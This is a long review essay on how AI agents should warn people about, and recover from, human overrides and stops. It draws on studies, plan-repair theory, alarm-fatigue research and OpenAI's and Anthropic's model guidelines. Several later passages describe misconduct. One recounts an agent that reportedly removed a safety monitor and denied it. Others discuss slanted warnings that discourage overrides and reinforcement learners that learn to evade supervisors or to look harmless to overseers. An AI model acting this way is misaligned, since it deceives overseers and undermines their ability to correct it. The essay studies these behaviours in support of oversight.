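Newer models are much better at tracing consequences, but they can still miss distant ones when asked directly. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to schedule a review for Friday at three because the user is free that afternoon. If the user then mentions a Friday afternoon flight, the agent should drop the review, even though nobody has mentioned the review.

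Their system, StateGraph, builds a graph of such dependencies. It proposes possible links from clues such as shared events or the word "because". It then asks a model, for each link, whether the later item would still hold if the earlier one were false and everything else stayed the same. When a fact changes, StateGraph withdraws an item only if it strictly depended on that fact and nothing else supports it. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for finding the items a change undermined.

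| Method | One link away | Three or more links away |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the full history, revising without a graph | 64.2 | 25.7 |
| Full history supplied as an ordinary memory | 72.5 | 42.6 |
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 75.1 |

Without the "would it still hold?" question, StateGraph's overall score fell from 79.5 to 65.9, and its rate of false withdrawals rose from 5.2 to 19.0 percent. These results are preliminary because the researchers wrote all 50 cases themselves, with only ten in the most distant group, and tested one model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, with reasoning switched off. A stronger model that reasoned first might benefit less from the graph.

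### An extracted graph or a fresh calculation?

In *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, Retinraj (2026) compared using a dependency graph to update a plan with recalculating the whole plan. An agent read business records and made a plan, such as choosing a supplier and deciding who had to approve the purchase. A model then extracted the dependencies from the plan, the rules and the records the agent had read. After each of four changes to the facts, the agent either revised only the decisions the graph flagged or recalculated the whole plan from all the current facts. The table shows percentages for 120 such tasks.

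| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted dependencies that were real | 99.9 | 100 |
| Real dependencies that the model extracted | 94.9 | 82.4 |
| Whole plan correct, using the extracted graph | 87.6 | 73.3 |
| Whole plan correct, using a verified graph | 98.0 | 100 |
| Whole plan correct, recalculating everything | 99.4 | 100 |

Nearly every dependency in the graphs was real, but the graphs also left some out, and those omissions spoiled many plans. Some dependencies were missing because the agent had never needed to read the relevant records. If supplier A met the requirements, the agent might not read about suppliers B and C. When a later change ruled A out, the graph had no link to the alternatives.

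Giving the model a list of all the records and their fields, without the values, solved this for Sol but not for Luna. On 60 new tasks with the list, Sol's plans were always correct, while Luna's were correct 85 percent of the time.

Missing links did far more harm than false ones. When Retinraj deleted about 30 percent of the links, no plan was completely correct after a change. Adding false links made the agent review more decisions but hardly affected its accuracy. Reviewing only the directly linked decisions, and not the ones that depended on them, left just 9 percent of plans correct.

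The extracted graph also saved little money. Building and using it cost 3 percent less than full recalculation with Luna and 10 percent less with Sol. For plans this small, an agent may as well apply the edit to a copy of the plan, recalculate everything and compare the result with the original. Retinraj's tasks had explicit rules, one right answer and no actions to carry out, so the near-perfect scores for recalculation may not hold for a long, messy task.

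An agent can also run the edited plan in a copy of its environment. For the shop, the copy would need a realistic stream of orders. Without one, no order would go missing in the test, so the edit would look safe.

Graphs also differ in which dependencies they can represent. *FALAT* (2026), a method for tracing failures in recorded agent runs, has a model label whether each later step builds on an earlier step's output, decision or assumption. AMBIPOM's arrows show only data passed between steps. In the shop, the step that blocks orders passes no data to the erasure step, so such a graph would lack the most important link.

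### Comparing files and rerunning tests

Programming agents have another source of evidence, because they can see which code an edit changes and can often run tests. *Impact Is Not Invalidation* (Anand, 2026) tested several ways to predict whether an edit makes an earlier belief about the code false. Each belief was represented by a test that had passed before the edit, and rerunning that test afterwards showed whether the belief was still true. In the main comparison, 151 of 604 beliefs had become false.

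| How the method decides that a belief is false | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The edit touched a file the test uses | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| The edit touched a function or other named item the test uses | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| The edit touched lines that the test had run earlier | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| A model judges that the edit changes the program's behaviour | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| A model judges that this particular belief no longer holds | 0.79 | 0.72 |

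The last two rows are for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive model. The wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model. Claude Opus 5 reached a precision of 0.97 when asked about the particular belief, but only 0.31 when asked whether the edit changed the program's behaviour. When Anand rewrote the beliefs as ordinary sentences, which are closer to the text of a plan, Flash-Lite still had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.67.

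Tracing which lines a test runs finds most of the beliefs that an edit could affect, but most of the beliefs it finds remain true after the edit. Reopening the shop likewise affects step 5 without breaking it. An agent should therefore check whether each later step will still work after the edit, instead of asking only whether the edit is safe.

False alarms remain a problem when real breakage is rare. In the code that Anand collected, only 1.8 percent of beliefs became false after an edit. At that rate, the cheap model would raise about five false alarms for every correct one, and the line-tracing tool would raise about 26.

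Rerunning every test on a copy of the edited code shows what an override would break, but only where the tests cover it, and rerunning them all takes longer. The shop's own check, for example, passes even though 800 orders are missing from the copy.

Sometimes the agent cannot find out what an override would break. It may not know, for instance, whether another company's program writes to the old database. *EA-Graph* (2026) describes a memory system for programming agents in which a stored claim can be judged unaffected, affected or unprovable. Without the "unprovable" option, the agent would have to guess. The system also links each claim to the particular values it relies on, because many changes to a file don't affect those values.

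### When the agent departs from its plan

An analysis of the written plan becomes less reliable the further the agent departs from that plan. Oota and colleagues found that agents carried out all their stated steps in order in 12 to 68 percent of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. These figures may overstate how closely the agents' actions matched their plans, because the researchers allowed any number of extra actions between the stated steps.

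An unlisted action can depend on what a person changes. In the shop, the agent's count is not one of the six numbered steps. An agent that analyzes only those steps might propose a catch-up copy but leave the old count in place. The check would then reject a complete copy because it has 800 more records than the old count. The agent can also make the opposite error and flag a step it was never going to take.

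Software can make the plan more reliable by controlling the order in which the agent works. When Oota and colleagues did this, the success rate rose from 48 to 92 percent on simulated household tasks and from 36 to 44 percent on software repairs. Keeping to the plan may not explain all of the gain on household tasks, because the most successful method there tried several plans and kept the best result.

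Logs of what the agent has read and done can reveal hidden dependencies such as the count, but they cover only the past. For the remaining steps, the agent can list its intended actions afresh from the current state and analyse that list instead of the original plan. It may still depart from the new list, so any irreversible action needs its own test just before it runs. In the shop, the agent would compare the two databases record by record immediately before the erasure, regardless of what its earlier analysis had found.

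## How should an agent warn a person before an override?

Once an agent has found the steps that an override would break, it has to warn the person briefly and in time. It should name those steps and the likely loss, and say how sure it is of both. It should also suggest the least disruptive change that still gives the person what they want, and say how long that option stays open. No published study appears to have tested such dependency warnings with language-model agents. Related research suggests that specific explanations can help people choose, and that people learn to ignore warnings when false alarms are frequent.

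### A good warning and a bad one

Ten minutes into the copying, the shop's manager clicks to reopen ordering. A bad warning might read:

> This change may affect later steps and could cause data loss. Do you want to continue?

This warning is true, but it would fit almost any edit, so the manager learns nothing about this one. It also offers only two choices, so a manager who is alarmed will leave ordering closed and never learn that a catch-up copy was possible.

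A better warning would be:

> If ordering reopens now, the copy will miss about 800 new orders. The last step will erase them in 20 minutes, and the check won't catch this because it uses an old count. The loss is certain unless the plan changes, but the number is an estimate based on the usual 40 orders a minute. I suggest reopening now, then closing ordering for one minute before the switch to copy the new orders. You can choose this at any time in the next 20 minutes. From now on, the expected loss is 10 sales with this change, 200 sales if ordering stays closed, and 800 orders if it reopens and nothing else changes.

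The figure for keeping ordering closed matters as much as the others, because without it the manager's wish would look like the only source of loss.

The warning should also state separately how confident the agent is that an edit breaks a step and how confident it is in its estimate of the damage, because it can be sure of one and unsure of the other. If the agent gives a percentage, people need to know that it is calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 warnings given at 80 percent come true. If the agent has found no repair, it should say only that it found none, because a person may know of one it missed.

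The warning has to be short, or people will ignore it, as the rovers' planners ignored MAPGEN's long lists of constraints. The agent can keep the full chain of dependencies a click away.

### Seeing, foreseeing and changing

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a method for building robots that work closely with people. Designers first list how the person and the robot depend on each other in each part of a job, then work out what the interface must provide. These needs fall into three groups. Observability means each side can see the other's relevant status and knowledge of the task. Predictability means each can foresee the other's actions well enough to rely on them. Directability means each can influence what the other does.

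In the shop, the manager can see that ordering is closed and can reopen it, but can't foresee that the agent will erase the old database without counting again. Only the better warning includes this information, and it also gives the manager the new option of having the agent make an extra copy. Asiana's crew were in a similar position when the autothrottle went into HOLD without their noticing.

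Johnson and colleagues used the method for their winning entry in a 2013 simulated-robot contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The win is encouraging, but nobody built a version without the method for comparison, so we can't tell how much the method contributed.

### When to warn

The agent can warn the person when they approve the plan, when they edit it, or just before the first irreversible step.

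| Moment | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | No work is done yet, so changes are cheap | The agent doesn't know what the person will want to change |
| The edit | The agent can work out the effects of this particular edit | The person may be in a hurry |
| Before the first irreversible step | The agent can check what has actually gone wrong | Cheaper repairs may be gone, and the person may have left |

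When an agent asks a person to approve a plan, it should name only the few conditions that protect against serious harm, because nobody would read a warning about every possible edit. For the shop, one sentence would be enough: "Ordering must stay closed until the switch, or the last step will erase new orders." Approval is a good time for this warning because people seem to read plans more critically than single actions.

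A warning at the time of the edit can be much more specific. The agent doesn't always have to hold the edit back while the person reads. The shop loses ten sales for every minute that ordering stays closed, whereas reopening does no lasting harm before the switch. The agent could therefore reopen ordering at once, show the warning, and keep the shop trading from the old database until the manager answers. Holding the edit back makes sense when the edit itself does damage, for instance if the manager orders the erasure early.

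Some people have no time to read a warning. A pilot close to the ground, for example, needs a signal learned in training, such as the sound of a moving stabiliser, which the Nagoya crew never heard.

Just before an irreversible step, the agent can report 800 missing orders as a fact rather than a prediction, because it has made its final comparison of the databases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) recounts an example of a check at this point from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. In the example, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying one whose bank details have changed. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), already told models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

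This last check can't replace the earlier warning, because some losses build up gradually. If the manager slows the copying down, the shop will have lost the extra sales before the agent is ready to erase anything.

### How many warnings are too many?

Suppose the agent does hold the edit back, and the manager needs a minute to read the warning. That costs ten sales whether or not the warning is right. A correct warning that leads to the extra copy saves 790. If r is the chance that the edit breaks a later step, a single warning is worth giving when

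790r > 10,

so even a chance of 1.3 percent is enough.

That threshold is too low for an agent that gives many warnings, because people who see too many false ones stop responding. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies of software that warns doctors as they prescribe and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the alerts. Many of those decisions were probably right, but when most alerts are irrelevant, people learn to dismiss the important ones too.

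*Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that most participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. Suppose people treat an agent's warnings the same way, and 20 of every 1,000 edits are harmful. The table compares a sensitive detector, which flags 90 percent of harmful edits and 10 percent of harmless ones, with a stricter one, which flags 70 percent and 1 percent.

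| | Sensitive | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful edits flagged, out of 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Harmless edits flagged, out of 980 | 98 | 10 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 16% | 58% |
| Harmful edits prevented | 3 | 8 |

The strict detector misses more harmful edits than the less strict one but prevents more than twice as many, because people believe its warnings more often. The exact figures depend on an invented detector and a crude model of trust. People may well trust a warning more if it names the orders at risk.

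An agent can also match the form of its warning to the stakes. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals whose software used the same knowledge of drug interactions. Only one ranked its alerts by severity. Doctors there accepted 29 percent of the moderately severe alerts, compared with 10 percent at the other hospital. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but an agent could apply the same idea by interrupting people only for large or irreversible losses and listing smaller ones beside the plan.

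### Do warnings and explanations change what people do?

The closest evidence comes from planning software that explains what people would have to give up to reach a goal. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* reports a preliminary user study of these explanations. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) followed this with a larger experiment, *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, with about 100 online participants for each of three planning problems. In that experiment, people who could see the explanations found better trade-offs than people who couldn't.

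That result supports telling people about dependencies, but the participants asked for the explanations while they were choosing goals. Someone overriding a running agent hasn't asked for an explanation and may not want to read one.

The study by Fouilhé and colleagues can't settle this either, because all 131 participants had explanations, with no comparison group. The researchers kept only people who had used the explanations at least once, which suited their question but leaves unknown how many would have ignored them. A bonus of up to £5 for better plans also gave participants a reason to pay attention.

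RADAR, a decision-support system, comes closer to a warning because it offers advice unprompted. *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning* (2016) describes a design in which a person builds the plan while the software offers suggestions and alerts, which the person may ignore. *RADAR-X* (2020) describes a later version that gives contrastive explanations. The person names an alternative they had in mind, and the software explains what is wrong with it or suggests a revised plan. *RADAR-X* cites a 2019 study by Grover and colleagues in which such support made decisions more efficient, improved their quality, and left users more satisfied. However, RADAR's users were in charge of the plan from the start, so they weren't overriding an agent.

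A display can help people even without a message. Nagavalli and colleagues distinguish understanding what a robot swarm is doing now from predicting how it will respond to a command. In their experiment, the displays that helped people showed the quantities the robots were trying to agree on. An agent's display could similarly mark the finished steps that the remaining steps rely on, so that a person sees the risk before deciding on an edit.

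Studies of language-model agents have mostly tested messages from users to agents, rather than from agents to users. In SWE-Touch, messages from a simulated user barely changed the agents' success rates, but this is not evidence of how people respond to messages from agents.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give people a running agent and reasons to override it, some sound and some mistaken, and randomly assign them to see no warning, a vague one or a specific one. They would have to count the good overrides that people abandoned as well as the harmful ones they avoided, because otherwise a warning that scared everyone into leaving the agent alone could score very well.

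### Talking people out of justified overrides

Such abandoned overrides are the main objection to dependency warnings. An agent may report a dependency that doesn't exist, or overrate the plan it was already following. If people believe 16 percent of the sensitive detector's warnings, as in the calculation above, they give up about 15 harmless edits to prevent three harmful ones. With the strict detector, they give up about six to prevent eight. Some of those harmless edits would have been valuable.

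The bias could also come from training. Developers reward agents for finishing tasks, and an agent finishes more of them when people don't intervene. If alarming warnings discourage people from intervening, training may favour such warnings even though nobody intended it. A warning can be biased without containing a false statement, for example by leaving out the 200 sales that the shop loses by staying closed.

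Researchers call an agent corrigible if it stays open to correction and shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates conditions for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. The agent must shut down when asked, must not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and must not try to get the button pressed. A warning slanted to deter an override goes against the spirit of the second condition, and one slanted to provoke a shutdown goes against the third. Honest warnings also influence people, so a better test than influence alone is whether the agent would have given the same facts if they had favoured the other choice. Developers can support this by never rewarding an agent when someone withdraws an override.

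One safeguard against slanted or mistaken warnings is to make each warning easy to check. The manager can look up when the agent last counted the records, and so can a colleague or a separate program. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) shows how a person can dispute a warning, using RADAR in a firefighting exercise. RADAR has a rule that the commander must inform the fire chief before sending out big engines or rescuers. The commander disagrees, and RADAR shows exactly where their assumptions differ. The commander then accepts the rule for rescuers but rejects it for engines, and RADAR makes a new plan on that basis. If the commander is wrong about the engines, the new plan contains the mistake, but it is at least the commander's own decision, and others can see it.

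Another safeguard is to give the agent no veto. "Reopen only" should be as easy to choose as the agent's suggestion, and should work the first time. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes a domestic example from the Model Spec. A user who once asked not to be allowed to order sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate cake. OpenAI counts both simply ordering the cake and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether the user wants to make an exception or wait before deciding.

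Organisations can also audit old warnings against what happened. But when a person heeds a warning and drops an edit, nobody sees whether the edit would have caused harm. Outcomes are available for the warnings people ignored, but those warnings were probably less convincing. Running a sample of the dropped edits on a copy of the system would supply some of the missing outcomes. The auditors should also look for harmful edits that drew no warning, and the agent shouldn't judge the results.

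An agent should treat a request to stop differently from an edit: it should halt at once and explain afterwards what it has left unfinished. Arguing first would delay the person when delay may do the most harm, and it would give the agent a chance to talk them out of the stop. Under this rule, some stops will do harm that a warning could have prevented.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

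OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that its models increasingly have to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to people's intentions and oversight. OpenAI tries to limit that judgement in the new text. In passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI wants the model to raise consequences that a user may have overlooked, but warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Predicting that the user will change their mind doesn't entitle the model to act as if they already had.

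OpenAI has a new principle on human oversight that neither users nor developers can switch off. According to 日本時事新聞, it requires models to cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut them down, and to obey instructions to pause or abandon a task. A model that disagrees should say so through legitimate channels where they exist, but it must not hide or falsify relevant information or indirectly obstruct the correction. OpenAI's reason is that a model's judgement can be wrong even when the model is confident. The August 2026 version already said that models must not aim to escape shutdown, but it had no separate section on cooperating with oversight.

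Another rule in the Spec requires a model to get explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user much more than the request naturally implies. This suggests that a shop manager who reopens ordering hasn't agreed to have 800 orders erased, so the agent should ask before the last step. The user can now waive this rule. Until October, it belonged to the Spec's highest level, whose rules nobody could waive. Mowshowitz regrets the change and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases.

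Anthropic's rules are broadly similar. Under *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Claude should point out when a course of action seems mistaken while respecting the decision of the person in charge. It may object, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part in something it considers seriously wrong, but it may not deceive people, sabotage the work or resist being shut down or retrained. The constitution adds that when Claude works on a long task on its own, a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. Anthropic ties the priority on oversight to the present "critical period of AI development", so it may relax that priority later.

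An agent's right to decline matters when a person changes its plan. If the agent refuses to carry out an edited step, it prevents the edit from working as the person intended, even though it hasn't resisted a shutdown. It should at least say clearly that it has refused, so that someone else can do the step.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An agent that can misreport its past actions can also misreport what an override would break, so someone should be able to check its warnings independently.

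## What should an agent do after an override or a stop halfway through?

After a person overrides its plan, the agent should hold off on actions it can't undo, find out what has changed, and adjust the rest of the plan to the person's decision. People can follow a small repair to the old plan more easily than a new plan, but a repair may be worse when the override has undermined most of the remaining steps. A stop raises a different problem because it can leave work half-finished, which can be worse than not starting.

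### The order of work

A sensible order after an override is:

1. Pause every irreversible action. Harmless work can continue.
2. Read the present state again, including anything the agent noted earlier about the part that changed.
3. Treat the person's change as a constraint that the new plan has to respect, unless it conflicts with the goal.
4. If it does conflict, ask the person which of the two should give way.
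5. Adapt the remaining steps.
6. Test everything the change touched, then release the paused actions.

Pausing comes first because the rest takes time, and the agent might otherwise destroy something while it is still working out what happened.

When the shop's manager reopens ordering at minute ten, the agent should put the switch and the erasure on hold but keep copying, because copying does no harm. It then finds that new orders are reaching the old database and its count is out of date. The agent must now treat open ordering as a constraint, so it can't simply block ordering again. The catch-up copy would close ordering for a minute, which partly reverses the manager's decision, so the agent should ask first. The manager has 20 minutes to answer before the copying ends, and if they don't, the shop can keep trading from the old database. After the catch-up copy, the agent compares the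 two databases record by record, and only then erases the old one.

When a user's edit conflicts with the goal, an agent can go wrong by leaving the edit in place or by quietly removing it. In most of the failures that Tan and colleagues audited, the agent left the user's conflicting code in place. An agent that quietly removed such code would have passed those tests, but in real work it would also remove good changes whose purpose it didn't understand. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way. That works when the two disagree only about the method. If the edit puts the goal out of reach, the person has to choose between them.

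The evidence for this sequence is piecemeal. The agents tested by Liu and colleagues answered far more questions correctly when they had to view the exact changes first, which supports rereading the state. In SWE-Touch, it mattered whether an agent's tests exercised the behaviour the user had changed, which supports the last step. It is still unknown whether the six steps together work better than a simpler routine, such as always replanning.

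### Repairing the old plan or making a new one

Plan repair changes the remaining steps of the existing plan so that it works again, while replanning makes a new plan from the present state. Repair does not in general take less computation than replanning, even when most of the plan already exists. *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) compared the two approaches in the worst case and found no provable gain from reusing a plan. "Conservative" reuse, which keeps as much of the old plan as possible, can even be strictly harder than planning from scratch, because the planner must not only find a plan that works but also make sure that no other working plan keeps more of the old steps.

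Worst cases are a poor guide to ordinary disruptions, which often leave most of a plan intact. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared the two approaches in experiments. As *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) summarises their results, repair could produce new plans faster than replanning and with fewer revisions. Fox and colleagues also argued that stability is valuable in itself, because observers and cooperating agents rely on a plan being predictable. They measured how far a new plan departs from the old one by counting the actions that appear in only one of them:

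distance = actions dropped from the old plan + actions added in the new one.

In one set of runs in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026), repair changed 8.9 percent of the actions in the original plan's first step, while replanning changed 66.0 percent. Someone about to carry out that step would need only a small correction after a repair, but a new briefing after replanning.

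Travel planning gives similar results for some disruptions. In *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026), when an attraction on the itinerary closed, replanning from the old plan kept 81 percent of the itinerary, while replanning from scratch kept 35 percent. But in another of its comparisons, the two methods kept almost equal shares, 68.0 and 66.8 percent, and starting from the old plan lost slightly more quality. Tewari also describes a 2026 travel benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, in which replanning changed six to nine slots of an itinerary and repair changed one or two. No single method did best in every situation in that benchmark.

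### What a changed step costs the people following the plan

The shop example shows that a worse plan can be the right one to keep. At minute ten, five steps are left: finish the copy, check it, switch, reopen ordering and erase. The repair keeps all five and adds three: a brief block on ordering, a catch-up copy and a new count. Its distance from the old plan is therefore 3.

Suppose the agent could instead start a tool that copies all the records and passes on each new order as it arrives. The new plan would be to start the tool, compare the databases, switch and erase. It drops three of the old steps and adds two, so its distance is 5. It doesn't close ordering again, so the total loss stays at 100 sales, compared with 110 for the repaired plan.

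Tewari puts a price on each changed action, to stand for the trouble it causes everyone who relied on the old plan. If σ is that price and computing costs are negligible, repair is better when

σ × (distance of new plan − distance of repair) > value lost by repairing.

In the shop this gives 2σ > 10, so the manager should prefer the repair if each changed step causes more trouble than losing five sales. That is plausible if warehouse and support staff have arranged their evening around the old steps. If nobody else is following the plan, σ is zero and the new plan is better. Tewari concludes that when replanning takes no effort, the only reason to keep a plan is that others depend on it. Language models are making replanning easier, so the choice will increasingly depend on this reason. Whoever runs the agent has to choose σ, because the formula doesn't determine it.

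The shape of the plan also matters. After a change to one step, the agent has to recheck that step and everything that depends on it. If the changed step is equally likely to be any of the n steps, Tewari shows that the average number to recheck is

1 + R/n,

where R is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or through steps between them. Twelve steps that each depend on the one before have 66 such pairs, so the average is 6.5. If the same 12 steps form three separate chains of four, there are 18 pairs and the average is 2.5. Under Tewari's model, an agent should repair a plan when the damaged share is small, replan when it is large, and abandon the goal when even the best new plan isn't worth its cost. An agent whose steps form one long chain will therefore reach the point of replanning after a much smaller override. The count is a worst case, since an edit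 often leaves some dependent steps valid, as reopening ordering did for step 5.

Repairing the old plan makes sense when people still have their own steps to carry out, have approved the plan, or have little time to read. Repair suited the Mars rover planners, for example, who had to defend each plan at a meeting. Replanning makes sense when the agent will finish the job alone or when the override has changed the purpose of most later steps. If people have to follow a new plan, the agent should show them how it differs from the old one, starting with the next step.

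A new plan can change only a few steps and still break a promise. For example, a repaired itinerary that moves only the dinner is close to the old one, but it is no use to the friend who has booked the table. Tewari credits Talamadupula and colleagues with distinguishing replanning that stays similar to the old plan from replanning that respects commitments. Respecting commitments seems more important for an agent that works with people.

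Each time an agent repairs its plan after an override, the repair leaves constraints that make the next one harder. Tewari calls this patch debt. After the third or fourth override, the agent may do better to start again, even if it would have repaired the plan after any one of them alone.

### Why half a task can be worse than none

Many tasks use up resources at every step but produce a benefit only at the end. Suppose an agent books a trip to a concert in three steps. The flight costs €400, €340 of which is refundable. The hotel costs €300 and is fully refundable. The concert ticket costs €150 and is non-refundable. The whole trip is worth €1,200 to the traveller, but any part without the rest is worth nothing.

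| Booked so far | Value if left like that | Value after cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €0 | €0 |
| Flight | −€400 | −€60 |
| Flight and hotel | −€700 | −€60 |
| All three | +€350 | −€210 |

The worst time to stop is just before the last step. This happened at Nagoya, where the first officer disconnected the autopilots but left the stabiliser at the limit they had moved it to.

Database engineers worked out a method for such cases in the 1980s. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described it in *Sagas* (1987). A saga is a long job split into short steps T₁ to Tₙ. Each step except the last has a compensating action, C₁ to Cₙ₋₁, that makes up for it. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either every step runs,

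T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ,

or the first few run and the system compensates for them in reverse order,

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

If the concert sells out after the agent has booked the flight and the hotel, the agent cancels the hotel and then the flight, and the traveller loses €60. The last step needs no compensating action because the job is complete once that step succeeds.

Compensating for a step doesn't fully undo it. The airline keeps its fee, and while the agent held the last hotel room, someone else may have booked elsewhere. The agent should normally leave the action it can't take back until last, because if it buys the ticket first and then finds no flight, it loses €150. But if tickets are selling quickly, leaving them until last makes a wasted flight booking more likely. Checking that the flight, hotel and ticket are all available before paying for any of them reduces the risk in either order.

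An override can break the compensating actions as well as the steps ahead. Suppose the traveller steps in after the first booking and swaps the flight for a cheaper, non-refundable one. Every later step still works, so the agent finds nothing wrong if it checks only the remaining plan. But its list of compensating actions still shows a €60 charge for cancelling the flight, when cancelling now costs the whole fare. After an override, the agent should therefore recheck its compensating actions and warn the traveller if a step can no longer be reversed.

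### Agents that roll back their work

Software agents can often restore an earlier copy of what they changed, which is better than compensating for the change. *STRATUS* (2025) describes a team of language-model agents that repair faults in cloud services. If an attempted fix makes the service worse, the software undoes it and the agents try something else. On two collections of test faults, the team's success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. The systems also differed in other ways, so rollback may not explain all of the gain.

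Rolling back an action can also hinder an agent. The critic that hindered one agent so much in the experiment by Vasudev and colleagues sometimes intervened by undoing the agent's latest action. An undo helps only if the action was wrong and the agent then does something better.

After a partial intervention, rolling back also risks undoing the person's work. If the agent restores a folder to its state at the start of the job, it erases any corrections the person has made since then, which amounts to overriding them without saying so. The checkpoints Anthropic added to Claude Code in September 2025 covered the agent's edits but not the user's edits or the effects of commands the agent had run. Excluding the user's edits gives them some protection, but because the effects of commands are also excluded, the restored files may no longer match a database or server that the agent changed.

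Rollback can't recall a sent email, and it can restore an erased database only if someone backed it up beforehand. Irreversible actions were rare in Anthropic's data on agents, but an agent should still save them for last or wait for a person to confirm them.

### Safe stopping points

A safe stopping point is a point in a task where work can stop without leaving a harmful half-finished state. The shop's original plan has few of them.

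| Where the agent halts | What it leaves behind | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Before blocking orders | The shop as it was | Yes |
| During the copying | A closed shop that loses ten sales a minute | No |
| After the switch, before reopening | A closed shop with a complete new database | No |
| After reopening, before the erasure | An open shop and two databases | Yes |

An override can change where it is safe to halt. Once the manager has reopened ordering, halting during the copying is safe, because the shop is trading normally from the old database. But halting just after the switch is now worse, because the live database lacks the 800 orders placed during the last 20 minutes of copying, at 40 a minute. An agent that relies on its original list of safe halting points would halt in the wrong place.

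A request to stop may come between two safe points. An agent that may carry on until it judges the situation safe has an excuse to ignore any stop, but one that must freeze immediately may leave the shop closed all night. To avoid both problems, the manager and the agent could agree before the job starts on a short exit for each stage, such as "reopen ordering on the database now in use". Pressing stop would run only that exit, so the agent would have no decision to make at that moment. People should still have a plain halt as well, in case they want to prevent the exit itself.

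Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, so developers will have to work that out for each use. An agent that moves a shop's orders would probably not count as high-risk. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

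An agent may also want to stop because of its own doubts. Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation they have concerns about rather than stop partway through. Claude should ideally raise its concerns before it starts a task, because an incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. This advice concerns when to object and gives Claude no reason to resist a person who wants it to stop. An agent can't raise concerns in advance about problems it discovers only during the task, so a plan with frequent safe stopping points is better protection in those cases.

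### What agents learn from being overridden

An agent that learns from experience may learn unwanted behavior from being overridden. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and comes to prefer the actions that earn more. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, point out that if interruptions reduce such an agent's reward, it may learn to avoid them, for example by disabling the stop button. They formally define an agent that learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them, and prove that one common learning method, Q-learning, already meets this definition and that another, Sarsa, meets it after a small modification.

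The two methods differ in how they estimate the value of an action. Both add the immediate reward r to the value of what comes next, which they discount by a factor γ because it lies in the future:

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel through a hall or along a back corridor. It earns 10 if it gets through the hall, but half the time a supervisor there turns it back and it earns 2. The corridor has no supervisor, and the robot earns 7 by taking it. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning values the hall at 10 because it uses the value of the best next action, which is to go on. The robot therefore keeps choosing the hall, however often the supervisor steps in. Sarsa counts the supervisor's action as the robot's own next action, so it values the hall at ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6, and the robot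 learns to take the unsupervised corridor.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to many kinds of override, including limits on what an agent may do and damage to a robot's motors. They distinguish two ways an agent can avoid overrides. It can steer towards situations where they are rarer, as the robot does in the corridor, or it can act in ways that don't trigger them, for instance by looking harmless to an overseer.

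| Learning method | Steers away from overrides | Behaves so as not to trigger them |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No |
| Sarsa, using the action the agent chose | No | No |
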